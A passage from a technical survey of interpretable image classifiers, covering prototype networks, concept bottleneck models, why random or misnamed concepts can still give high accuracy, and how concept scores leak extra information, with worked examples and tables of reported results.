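If the cells have the values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the product is 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. The loss reaches zero only if both cells assign everything to the same prototype. A second loss makes sure that every prototype appears somewhere in each batch of images. Without it, the network could assign all patches to a single prototype.

Training then adds the classification loss and a linear layer whose weights can't be negative and mostly end up at zero. Any class can use any prototype, and the number of prototypes in use depends on the data. If an image contains none of the relevant prototypes, every class gets a low score and the model can return no prediction.

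Nauta and colleagues report that the prototypes correlate with labeled object parts. But the first loss compares a patch only with altered copies of itself. It provides no training signal for grouping the heads of two different wrens, so that grouping has to come from the backbone and the limited number of prototypes. PIP-Net also lacks the projection step that makes a prototype identical to a training patch. Its prototype is a position in a vector, and the training patches shown are examples that activate it. In this respect, the prototype resembles a direction found by a sparse autoencoder more than a prototype in ProtoPNet.

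### Transformer backbones

The networks above use convolutional backbones, in which information spreads gradually between neighboring cells. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and uses attention, which lets each patch's vector draw on the vectors of all the other patches. The assumption that a vector describes the pixels at its position is therefore weaker from the start.

Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoPFormer*, found that the prototypes of a ProtoPNet built on a transformer often respond to the background. They attribute this to the transformer's ability to connect distant parts of an image. To fix it, they add supervision that makes each local prototype concentrate on one part of the object.

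ProtoViT, from *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024), keeps the projection step. When the paper shows the training patches closest to a prototype, it leaves out the closest one, because that patch is the prototype itself. Projection is as exact here as in ProtoPNet, but attention mixes information from the rest of the photograph into each patch's vector, so we can learn less about the displayed patch from its vector. ProtoViT was more accurate than other prototype networks with transformer backbones and the same transformers without prototypes.

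According to *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026), earlier work showed that the best recent accuracy results come mainly from using cosine similarity instead of distance. TesNet, an earlier network that compares vectors this way, reached 82.7% accuracy on CUB with the ResNet-34 backbone and 2,000 prototypes, 3.2 points more than ProtoPNet. But TesNet also makes its prototypes more independent of one another, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the similarity measure.

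### Fixed, diverse and label-free prototypes in 2026

Recent papers try to simplify training or make the prototypes less repetitive. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the prototypes before training and trains only the backbone. Each class has m slots, and each slot is a separate axis of the output space, at right angles to all the others. As in PIP-Net, a softmax is applied across the slots in each grid cell, so raising one slot's value lowers the others. The network takes each slot's highest value over the grid, scales the resulting vector to length 1, and measures its distance to a fixed target for each class, which is 1/√m in the class's own slots and 0 elsewhere.

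Suppose there are two classes with two slots each, and the highest values are 0.9 and 0.8 for the first class and 0.1 and 0.2 for the second. Scaling the vector of these four values to length 1 gives about (0.73, 0.65, 0.08, 0.16). Its distance is 0.19 from the first class's target, (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), and 1.29 from the second's, so the model predicts the first class.

OPAL needs only the classification loss and a single stage of training. Carretero and colleagues report that it was more accurate than the same backbones without prototypes, and that it outperformed other interpretable models on most of the five datasets. They argue that competition between slots drives each one to a different part of the object, but the loss doesn't require this. If every cell divided its value equally between the two slots of the correct class, the highest values would be 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. After scaling,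 these match the target exactly, even though neither slot has picked out a part. Only experiments can therefore show whether the slots find separate parts, and Carretero and colleagues support their claim with example images.

OPAL also has no projection, and training never ties a slot to a particular patch of a training image. Its explanations mark the places in the new photograph where the predicted class's slots responded most strongly. They don't include a training example, the "that" in "this looks like that", unless someone searches the training images for one.

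Lin and Wright keep ProtoPNet's losses and projection-style prototypes but compute the features with ten attention heads, each combining information from across the image differently. The first prototype of every species uses only the first head, the second uses only the second, and so on. An additional loss rewards differences between heads. To measure the effect, they use CUB's part annotations to compute two scores from 0 to 1. Coverage is high if most prototypes fall on a part of the bird and most parts have a prototype. Diversity is high if the prototypes overlap little and are spread evenly over the parts.

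| Method (DenseNet-161) | Diversity | Coverage | Species identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.152 | 0.443 | 76.13% |
| ProtoPShare | 0.184 | 0.594 | 74.40% |
| One head per prototype | 0.277 | 0.589 | 81.57% |
| The same, with foreground masks | 0.427 | 0.596 | 81.69% |

Lin and Wright probably used full photographs, because their accuracy for ProtoPNet is close to the 75.7% that Chen and colleagues measured with this backbone on full photographs, and well below the 80.1% that Chen and colleagues measured on crops. Separate heads raised accuracy by more than 5 points. The masks increased diversity the most. They mark the bird's pixels, so training can penalize responses elsewhere. Like Chen and colleagues' boxes, the masks supply information that class labels don't contain.

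*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) uses no class labels in the first stage. The network learns a bank of prototypes from unlabeled recordings by making two views of the same source activate the prototypes in similar ways. An assignment procedure then matches prototypes to the classes of a new task, and projection ties each prototype to a labeled training example. The method outperformed prototype networks trained with labels when as few as 256 labeled examples were available, and people rated its explanations more favorably. But Song and colleagues tested it on electrocardiograms and audio, so its accuracy on photographs is unknown.

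### An example without a name

Human labels can show that a concept score's name is wrong, but a prototype has no name to check. CUB's annotations can show that a prototype falls on the wing, as in Lin and Wright's test, but not whether the network responds to the wing's color, stripes or outline. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on these networks and identified the quality and number of prototypes as the main open problem. They write that showing several patches for each prototype helps, but people still have to guess what the patches have in common. One network they describe, LucidPPN, separates color from other features but leaves shape and texture unexplained.

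The lack of a name also limits how people can intervene on a prototype. A birdwatcher can set "curved beak" to 0 because the beak in the photograph is straight, but no fact about the bird would show that a similarity of 3.954 is wrong or what should replace it. People can instead delete a prototype that shows the background, and Elhadri and colleagues describe methods built on this kind of feedback. Deleting prototypes works only if each one stands for one thing. If a prototype responds to both a wren's head and the reeds behind it, deleting it to remove the reeds also removes the evidence from the head.

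## How can a classifier be accurate when its concepts are wrong or meaningless?

A CBM can classify images well even if its concepts mean nothing. Schmalwasser and colleagues showed this by building CBMs with concept directions drawn at random from a normal distribution. They left the backbone unchanged and trained only the last layer. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached that of a classifier working directly on the backbone's features. Models with the same number of named concepts did only marginally better, whether the names came from Broden, ConceptNet or GPT-3.5. Results on CIFAR-10, CUB and a synthetic dataset were similar. Midavaine, Go and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, that random concepts can perform well.

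High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model's concepts match their names.

### How the last layer undoes random scores

Suppose that a backbone describes each image with two features, a₁ and a₂, and that an ordinary linear classifier computes the wren logit as 3a₁ − 2a₂. Someone now inserts two "concepts" with random weights and calls them "striped chest" and "curved beak":

- striped chest: s₁ = 2a₁ − a₂
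- curved beak: s₂ = −a₁ + a₂

These weights form a matrix with the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). The inverse of a matrix with rows (p, q) and (r, t) has the rows (t, −q) and (−r, p), divided by pt − qr. Here pt − qr is 2 − 1 = 1, so the inverse has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and it recovers the features from the scores:

- a₁ = s₁ + s₂
- a₂ = s₁ + 2s₂

Substituting these into the wren logit gives 3(s₁ + s₂) − 2(s₁ + 2s₂) = s₁ − s₂. A last layer with weights of 1 and −1 therefore reproduces the original classifier exactly. For an image with features of 2 and 1, the scores are 3 and −1, and both models compute a logit of 4. The explanation would attribute 3 of this to a striped chest and 1 to the absence of a curved beak, although neither score has anything to do with chests or beaks.

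Training the last layer for accuracy leads to suitable weights, so nobody has to calculate the inverse. The method fails only if pt − qr is zero, which means the two directions are parallel, and random directions practically never are. The same argument applies to longer vectors, so if a backbone has 512 features, 512 random concepts lose no information.

### When fewer directions are enough

With fewer concepts than features, the last layer may have to approximate. Srivastava and colleagues proved a limit on the error. Take any linear classifier on the features, with weights w. The best approximation that uses k random concepts has an expected squared error of at most

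λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²,

where d is the number of features and λ is their variance in the direction in which they vary most. With 256 concepts for 512 features, the middle factor is one half, and with 512 concepts it is zero. The limit applies to the logits. Predictions can survive a fairly large error, because the correct class only needs to keep the highest logit.

Schmalwasser and colleagues explain why even fewer directions may be enough. If the third feature is the sum of the first two in every image, two random concept directions can be enough to recover all three. More generally, if all feature vectors lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m random directions allow exact recovery, however many features each vector has.

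The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma extends the argument to cases without such a subspace. If K is at least on the order of log(n)/ε², then K random directions, suitably scaled, preserve the distances between all pairs of n points to within a fraction ε, with high probability. Images that are far apart in the feature space then stay far apart in the concept scores, so the scores retain the information about their classes. A later version covers all the points on a smooth, curved surface, where K grows in proportion to the surface's dimension m but only with the logarithm of the number of features.

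This explanation requires the feature vectors to lie on or near a low-dimensional surface. Studies support this for realistic datasets, but it may not hold everywhere. Strongly curved surfaces also need more directions. The last layer must be able to undo the projection. A linear last layer, which most CBMs have, can do this for a flat subspace, but a curved surface may require a nonlinear network.

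The guarantee is also loose. A standard form of the lemma requires about 450 directions to guarantee that the squared distances between CUB's 11,788 photographs are preserved to within 50%, which is close to the 512 features of a common backbone. Experiments are better evidence of how few directions are enough in practice.

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used phrases of one to five random English words as concepts and scored them with CLIP. On CUB, 512 random phrases worked as well as 512 attributes written by GPT-3. Accuracy fell only slightly with 256 phrases but dropped sharply with 64. Yan and colleagues suspect that CLIP's vectors for random words are nearly at right angles to one another, so each phrase adds new information about the image. They also tried phrases made of random colors and the word "wings", whose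 vectors are more alike. These phrases preserved less information than random words when there were many concepts, but did better when there were few.

### Replacing the learned layer with the true rule

One way to test concept scores is to stop the last layer from compensating for meaningless ones. Schmalwasser and colleagues did this with Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects that each have a shape, a color and a texture, such as a red striped square. They trained a small backbone on images with several objects, then built CBMs to sort images of single objects into 36 classes. A program generates the images, so every concept label is correct and the rule that determines the class from the concepts is known.

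One experiment tested each set of concept scores with two last layers. One layer learned its weights from the scores as usual, and the other, the oracle layer, applied the true rule. If the scores for "striped" and "red" measure those concepts, the oracle layer classifies correctly. If only the learned layer succeeds, it must be using information in the scores other than the named concepts. Independent training is similar because it also prevents the last layer from adapting to the detectors.

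The first four rows of the table show post-hoc CBMs trained on correct concept labels from different kinds of images. The next three rows show Label-free CBMs, and the last row shows a VLG-CBM. These four models were trained on the task's own images.

| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, learned layer | Class accuracy, oracle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
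| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned layer was almost perfect in every row, so we can't use its accuracy to distinguish good concepts from bad ones. With concepts from abstract patterns, accuracy fell from 100% to 21% when the oracle layer replaced the learned one. With Grounding DINO's labels, it fell to 4%, just above the 2.8% expected from guessing.

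Concept accuracy can also be misleading. Grounding DINO's labels led to 85% concept accuracy, but each image shows only one shape, one color and one texture, so a detector can often be right by predicting "absent". In the second row, concept accuracy was only 70%, yet the oracle layer was almost always right. That model's concept directions closely matched the true ones (cosine similarity 0.97). Probably only the cutoff between "present" and "absent" was wrong, and the correct color still got the highest score.

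Similarity between directions is not a reliable test either. The directions learned by the model trained on flipped labels had a similarity of only 0.02 to the true ones, although the model's concepts were 98% accurate. Very different directions can produce almost the same scores if the features are correlated. This also makes the near-zero similarities that Ramaswamy and colleagues found between directions from different datasets less alarming.

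### Concepts learned from the wrong images

Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two causes of these failures. The first is that the images used to learn a concept differ from the images in the task. A direction that separates striped from plain abstract patterns may separate images of single objects by some other feature, even though "striped" means the same in both sets.

They adapt a bound from earlier work on transferring models between datasets:

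error on the task ≤ error on the concept data + ½ × divergence + two further terms.

The remaining terms account for the limited number of images and the error that even the best shared detector would make. The divergence measures how much the backbone's features differ between the two sets of images. To estimate it, one trains a simple classifier to predict from an image's feature vector which set the image belongs to. If the classifier's error rate is e, the divergence is about 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess (e = 0.5) and 1.6 when it is wrong for 10% of the images.

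This measure is practical because it needs no concept labels for the task's images. Its correlation with the detectors' actual loss of accuracy between datasets was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 in a comparison of CUB with Broden. The second result covers only two collections of photographs. Some of their concepts also matched only roughly, such as "upperparts" in CUB and "body" in Broden, so part of the error may come from a difference in meaning.

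A high divergence suggests that a concept may fail but doesn't prove it. The classifier might separate two sets of photographs by their backgrounds, even though a stripe detector works on both. If the classifier separates the sets perfectly, half the divergence is 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate.

### Label errors that follow a pattern

The second cause affects models that learn from a VLM's labels. Suppose a VLM labels every photograph that contains water "boat". Photographs of empty lakes are then wrongly labeled, and because they all contain water, a detector trained on these labels learns to treat water as evidence of a boat.

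Schmalwasser and colleagues show that such errors are harmless if, for every concept and feature, the product of the label error and the feature's value averages to zero over all images. A linear detector trained on the faulty labels is then also the best detector for the true ones. In the boat example, the average for a water feature is positive, so the condition fails.

Random mistakes do much less damage. If a quarter of the labels for "striped" are flipped at random, the average label falls from 1 to 0.75 for striped objects and rises from 0 to 0.25 for plain ones. With enough images, a detector can learn to predict these averages, and a threshold of 0.5 still separates the two groups. Such a detector agreed with only 75% of the noisy labels but 98% of the true ones.

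That seems to conflict with the results of Park and colleagues on CUB, where flipping 20% of the labels greatly lowered species accuracy. The results probably differ because CUB has fewer examples of each concept. Most CUB concepts are rare, and if a concept is present in 5% of the photographs, flipping 20% of the labels produces almost five false positives for every true one. A few thousand photographs may be too few to average out these errors. The concepts in Elements are common and visually simple.

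To detect the second cause, Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring the size of the label errors and their correlation with the backbone's features. The concepts are at risk when both are high. On Elements and on 50 concepts from CUB, errors by CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all correlated significantly with the features, while errors from random flips showed almost no correlation. This lack of correlation is somewhat surprising, because flips lower the labels of images with the concept and raise the labels of images without it, which should cause some correlation with any feature that tracks the concept.

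The second measure ranks the annotators in the opposite order from the oracle layer. On Elements, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Schmalwasser and colleagues call Grounding DINO the preferred annotator under this criterion. Under the oracle layer, the results were 4%, 54% and 78%, respectively. The correlation therefore can't replace a direct test of the scores, and unlike the divergence, it requires the true concept labels.

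Elements is a harsh test for these annotators because they were trained on natural photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's failure to the unfamiliar images of geometric shapes on white backgrounds. The model labeled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but had trouble detecting the other concepts. The 4% shows how completely a learned layer can hide bad concepts, but we can't use it to estimate how bad VLG-CBM's concepts are on photographs of birds. Better evidence for photographs comes from the CelebA results of Debole and colleagues, where accurate class predictions also came with poor concept scores.

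### Limiting the number of concepts per class

Random concepts work best when the last layer can combine many of them. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing CBMs at the same number of effective concepts (NEC). The NEC is the number of nonzero weights in the last layer divided by the number of classes. In the invented example with three concepts and two birds, all six weights are nonzero, so the NEC is 3.

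To reach a chosen NEC, they train the last layer with a penalty on its weights, adjust the penalty until the NEC is close to the target, and then set the smallest remaining weights to zero. They recommend an NEC of 5 because people can inspect five concepts without much effort. The table shows class accuracy at an NEC of 5.

| Dataset and backbone | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
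| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

Random concepts fell well behind in most rows, as intended, but in the last row they beat Label-free CBM by 15 points. The ResNet-18 backbone had been trained to tell the 200 species apart, so its features contain little besides species. The limit also applies to each class separately, so every species can use its own five most helpful directions out of 512 random ones. A low NEC therefore does little to stop random concepts from scoring well when the backbone has already been trained on the classes.

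The measure also favors long concept lists with few weights per class. The method of Yan and colleagues uses a short list and connects every concept to every class, so an NEC of 5 leaves it with five concepts for all 200 species. Its accuracy on CUB with CLIP was 3.63%, far below that of random concepts. De Santis and colleagues point out the opposite problem for tasks with few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in total, even if a class looks very different from one photograph to the next. They instead count the concepts needed to cover 95% of the contributions to each prediction. If the count has to cover 100%, it equals the NEC.

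Neither count measures whether a concept's name is right. De Santis and colleagues replaced all of VLG-CBM's concept names for CUB with random phrases such as "bird pizza". They included "bird" so that Grounding DINO would find a match in at least some photographs. With only one or two concepts contributing to each prediction, the model almost matched the original network's accuracy.

This works because VLG-CBM looks for each concept only in photographs of its assigned species. If "bird pizza" is assigned to the wren, only wrens can get a positive label for it, so learning the concept is nearly the same as learning to recognize wrens. The last layer needs just one concept per species, so limiting the number of concepts has no effect.

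When De Santis and colleagues had the detector look for every concept in every photograph, accuracy fell substantially for both real and random names. Real names then gave slightly higher accuracy than random ones when few concepts contributed. In their own method, which uses GPT-4.1 to label the images, real names had an advantage with three to five contributing concepts but not with ten or more. Even at low counts, accuracy with random names was far above chance. It is therefore useful to compare a model with a copy that has random names, as well as keeping NEC low, because the comparison shows how much of the accuracy depends on the names.

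### Random words in CLIP prompts

Random text can also match the accuracy of real descriptions without a trained last layer. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a waffle." An earlier method adds GPT-3 descriptions, such as "which has a round shape", to the class name and averages the similarities over each class's descriptions. This raises accuracy, and the descriptions seem to explain the prediction.

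*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced GPT-3's descriptions with random words and strings of characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m". Average accuracy over eight datasets was 57.34% with plain prompts, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with random text.

A classifier can stay accurate with meaningless descriptions because every prompt still contains the class name. No layer here could undo the effect of those descriptions, as one can with random concept directions. Roth and colleagues argue that averaging over many variations of the prompt gives a more robust estimate of how CLIP represents the name. When they used only the best-matching description for each class instead of the average, accuracy over 11 datasets fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below the 55.01% for plain prompts. If CLIP were recognizing the described properties,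 picking the best match should have helped.

CLIP's predictions depend partly on the descriptions. When Roth and colleagues gave each class the descriptions of another class, average accuracy on the eight datasets fell from 58.56% to 55.03%. Much of the drop came from satellite images, where accuracy fell from 43.29% to 33.63%. But on the bird dataset CUB, accuracy was 52.47% with the correct descriptions and 52.52% with those of other species. A list of field marks shown next to CLIP's prediction for a bird would therefore explain almost nothing about why CLIP chose that species.

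## Do concept scores carry information that their names do not state?

Leakage can decide a prediction even when every concept score fits its name. Suppose a CBM has to separate wrens from finches, which are equally common, and that "striped chest" is its only concept. All the birds have striped chests, so a classifier that received only the true concept value could do no better than guess. But suppose the network scores every wren at 0.91 and every finch at 0.97. The last layer can then separate the species by computing

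finch logit − wren logit = 50 × score − 47.

This is −1.5 for the wrens and +1.5 for the finches, so the model gives each bird's true species a probability of 82%. Its explanation is "striped chest" in both cases.

Joint training, which adds the task loss to λ times the concept loss, encourages this kind of leakage. The usual concept loss for a property that is present is −log(score), which is 0.094 at a score of 0.91 and 0.030 at 0.97. Lowering the wrens' scores from 0.97 to 0.91 therefore raises the concept loss by about 0.03 per bird, averaged over both species, but it cuts the task loss from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.20. This lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 15.

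The same leak makes a correct intervention harmful. If a birdwatcher sees the stripes on a wren and sets the score to 1, the difference between the logits becomes 3, and the model predicts "finch" with 95% probability.

### Irrelevant concepts that predict the class

Leakage doesn't require joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from the data, so both concepts were absent from every image, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. A classifier that used the true concept values would therefore be right 50% of the time.

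The concept detector was trained first, without labels showing which digits were odd. A second network, trained to predict odd or even from the detector's two scores, was 69% accurate.

Their explanation is that a score depends on how far an image lies from the detector's boundary between "present" and "absent", so the scores preserve some of the layout of the data. The "is a 4" and "is a 5" scores had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the direction in which the images vary most. A classifier that used only this direction was 86% accurate. The two scores were only stand-ins for the general shape of the digit, so their success at predicting odd digits does not show that looking like a 4 is evidence about whether a digit is odd.

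In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues left a concept out of the list. They generated data from three independent quantities. The concepts were whether each quantity was positive, and the task was to predict whether at least two of them were. With the true values of only two concepts, the best possible area under the ROC curve (AUC) is 0.875, because both answers are equally likely when the two concepts disagree. A jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its concept scores also predicted the missing third concept, with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three concepts are independent.

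Mahinpei and colleagues tried two remedies on such models, and neither stopped the leakage. They first added an unlabeled unit to hold the missing concept, but the unit didn't reliably learn that concept and sometimes learned the two labeled ones instead. They then used a method that makes the units uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and b = a², their correlation is zero, yet a determines b.

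### Defining and measuring leakage

The mutual information between two quantities, I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B), is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Write cᵢ for the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ for its score and Y for the class. Researchers distinguish two kinds of leakage:

- Leakage about the class means that the score contains more information about the class than the concept does: I(ĉᵢ; Y) > I(cᵢ; Y).
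- Leakage about other concepts means that the score contains more information about some other concept j than concept i does: I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ).

In the example with wrens and finches, the true concept contains no information about the species, while the score contains all of it, which is one bit. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second kind with a tumor's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) and its stage (how far it has spread). The two are correlated but have separate clinical definitions, and a score for grade that also encodes stage could mislead a doctor.

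Both definitions compare the score with the concept labels, so faults in the labels affect both. On CUB, a detector that recognizes the species and looks up the majority-vote label for "striped wing" has no leakage by these definitions, even if it never uses the wing.

Parisini and colleagues turned the definitions into two scores between 0 and 1. The concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept i is

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; Y) − I(cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)).

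The interconcept leakage (ICL) of concepts i and j compares two scores with each other, and then subtracts the dependence that the true concepts have anyway:

max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

A model's CTL and ICL are averages over its concepts and over pairs of concepts.

Parisini and colleagues tested the CTL and ICL scores by comparing them with the damage done by interventions. They measured the damage as how far the accuracy of a CBM, with all its concepts set to their true values, fell below that of a last layer trained on the true concepts. They did this for 60 or 70 models on each of six synthetic datasets. The correlation with the damage ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.48 to 0.86 for ICL. CTL correlated more strongly than an older leakage measure on all six datasets, but ICL did so on only three.

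Leakage can be completely invisible in ordinary accuracy figures. Two of the CBMs, trained on rendered 3D shapes, had perfect concept and task accuracy and differed only in λ. When every concept was set to its true value, task accuracy stayed perfect for the model with λ = 0.1 but fell to about 33% for the one with λ = 0.01.

CTL and ICL can miss leakage too, because they are computed from one score or one pair of scores at a time. Suppose all the wrens and finches have striped chests and curved beaks, and each of the two scores is 0.91 or 0.97 at random. For wrens the two scores are always equal, and for finches they always differ. Neither score alone gives any information about the species or the other score, so CTL and ICL are both zero, but together the scores identify the species. A linear last layer couldn't use this pattern, but a small network could.

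### Why scores leak

Parisini and colleagues used their measures to look for causes of leakage. A low λ was one, as expected, but raising λ reduced leakage without eliminating it. Models that passed unbounded scores to the last layer leaked more than models that passed probabilities, because unbounded scores can carry more extra information. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons.

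The remaining cause is the linear last layer, which makes the weights easier to read but can make the scores match their names less closely. Suppose a species has either a striped chest or a curved beak, but never both. No weighted sum of the true values can identify it, so joint training will distort the scores until a weighted sum works. When Parisini and colleagues made the true rule nonlinear and kept a linear last layer, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons.

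### Passing on only yes or no

The most direct remedy is to give the last layer only zeros and ones instead of scores. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, call models that do this hard CBMs, and those whose last layer receives probabilities soft CBMs. The last layer of a hard CBM is trained on the true concept labels. For a new image, the model draws yes-or-no values according to the concept probabilities, makes a prediction for each draw and averages the predictions. In the opening example, the last layer would receive a one for "striped" for both species throughout training, so it could not learn to use the difference between 0.91 and 0.97.

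How much this lowers accuracy depends on the task. The table shows class accuracy for soft and hard CBMs in experiments by Parisini and colleagues, who trained the soft models at a fairly high λ.

| Dataset and condition | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Toy data, all concepts | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Toy data, concept missing | 79.9% | 78.7% |
| Toy data, last layer too simple | 77.6% | 71.3% |
| 2D shapes, all concepts | 93.5% | 94.4% |
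| 2D shapes, concepts missing | 68.2% | 70.1% |
| 2D shapes, last layer too simple | 98.3% | 92.8% |
| 3D shapes, all concepts | 100% | 100% |
| 3D shapes, concepts missing | 67.5% | 65.3% |
| 3D shapes, last layer too simple | 99.8% | 85.4% |

Hard values barely reduce accuracy when the concepts are complete and the last layer can express the rule, but they reduce it by 5 to 14 points when the last layer is too simple. When concepts are missing, both kinds of model do badly, which seems to conflict with the near-perfect CBM of Mahinpei and colleagues. A high λ probably explains the difference, because it limits how much the scores can encode about the missing concepts.

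Havasi and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy of hard CBMs to two problems and propose a fix for each. One is that the usual detector predicts each concept separately. If an animal has either fur or scales and the detector gives each a probability of 50%, separate draws produce both in a quarter of cases and neither in another quarter. Their detector instead predicts the concepts in sequence, each from the image and the values already drawn, so it can learn that fur rules out scales.

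The other problem is an incomplete concept list. Here they add a side channel, a few extra yes-or-no units without names that the network learns for itself. A user can switch the side channel off. The model then replaces the extra values with the ones it would expect from the named concepts alone, which a small additional network estimates. The comparison also yields a measure of how complete the concepts are:

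I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X),

where C is the set of named concepts and X the image. In the earlier example with four species and a missing "red crown", the listed concepts supply 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the species, so the measure is 0.75.

When the concept list is incomplete, the user can leave the side channel on and accept that part of the prediction has no named explanation, or turn it off and limit the model to what the concepts contain. Restricting concepts to yes-or-no values doesn't fully prevent them from carrying unstated information either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digit images, much as random directions do in other CBMs.

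### Penalizing the extra information

Another remedy keeps continuous scores but penalizes whatever they contain beyond the concept. The goal is

I(ĉᵢ; X | cᵢ) = 0,

which means that for someone who already knows whether the chest is striped, the score reveals nothing more about the image. To approach this, training can add random noise to each score and penalize the squared distance between the score before noise and a target, with one target for "present" and another for "absent".

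The noise is essential because without it the last layer could amplify even the difference between 0.9400 and 0.9401. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, scores centered on 0.91 and 0.97 overlap so much that the best cutoff would correctly classify only 62% of the wrens and finches. The penalty also pulls the two centers together. But if the concept list is incomplete, a model that fully meets the goal is limited, like a hard CBM, to what the listed concepts can support.

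Moreau and colleagues penalize leakage about the class directly. Their model, f-CBM, uses a smooth estimate of CTL as a third term in the training loss. The term squares the difference between I(ĉᵢ; Y) and I(cᵢ; Y), so it also penalizes scores that contain too little information about the class. They phase the term in during training so that the model learns the concepts first.

They also replace the linear last layer with one that learns a curve for each concept's contribution to a logit, because a layer that is too simple causes leakage. For a sports article, for example, the contribution of "athletic performance" can rise with the score and then level off. The logit is still the sum of these contributions, so a reader can plot each curve separately, but the layer can't represent a rule that depends on a combination of concepts, such as "striped or curved, but not both".

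Moreau and colleagues tested f-CBM on news articles and on 15 of CUB's 200 species, using two sizes of CLIP as the backbone. The table gives the results for the birds.

| Model | Accuracy, small CLIP | CTL | Accuracy, large CLIP | CTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 91.3% | – | 95.8% | – |
| Independent training | 66.2% | 0.032 | 72.3% | 0.025 |
| Label-free CBM, adapted | 69.8% | 0.063 | 76.7% | 0.086 |
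| f-CBM | 79.3% | 0.026 | 85.3% | 0.045 |

f-CBM was the most accurate of the bottleneck models, though still more than 10 points below the model without a bottleneck. With the large backbone, it leaked more than the independently trained model. Its concept scores were also less accurate than that model's with both backbones.

The birds are a lenient test because the models received each photograph with a text description that Moreau and colleagues had generated from the bird's attribute labels. A model could therefore read a concept from the text without detecting it in the photograph.

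On the news articles, the penalty cut CTL from 0.279 to 0.075 and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. The curved last layer alone cut CTL from 0.208 to 0.145. f-CBM was the only model there whose accuracy rose consistently as more concepts received their true values. The independently trained model improved at first and then got slightly worse, so avoiding leakage during training doesn't guarantee that every correction will help.

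### Letting extra information through on purpose

Some designs accept leakage in exchange for accuracy. In a concept embedding model (CEM), each concept has a pair of vectors instead of a single number. The network computes both vectors from the image. One stands for "present" and the other for "absent", and a probability p mixes them:

p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector).

The last layer receives the mixed vectors of all concepts. Suppose that for a photograph of a wren the present vector for "striped chest" is (1, 0.2), the absent vector is (−1, 0.2), and p is 0.9. The mixture is (0.8, 0.2). A person who confirms the stripes sets p to 1, which gives (1, 0.2). The correction leaves the second number unchanged, and the network can use that number for anything that helps identify the species. Interventions therefore preserve the extra information, whereas in the opening example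 they destroyed it. During training, the model also receives true concept values at random, so it learns to respond to corrections.

Parisini and colleagues argue that this makes CEMs uninterpretable. The concept loss applies only to p, while the last layer uses the vectors. In their experiments with 16-dimensional vectors, the vectors for a yes-or-no concept formed extra clusters according to the class, whatever the training settings. A faithful representation would have formed only two uniform clusters, one for "present" and one for "absent". Models with more class information in their vectors were more accurate, while concept accuracy was unrelated to task accuracy. Raising λ, which reduces leakage in ordinary CBMs, made the vectors more informative about other concepts. These results come from small synthetic datasets, but the cause Parisini and colleagues identify, that nothing in training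 limits what the vectors contain, applies to any CEM.

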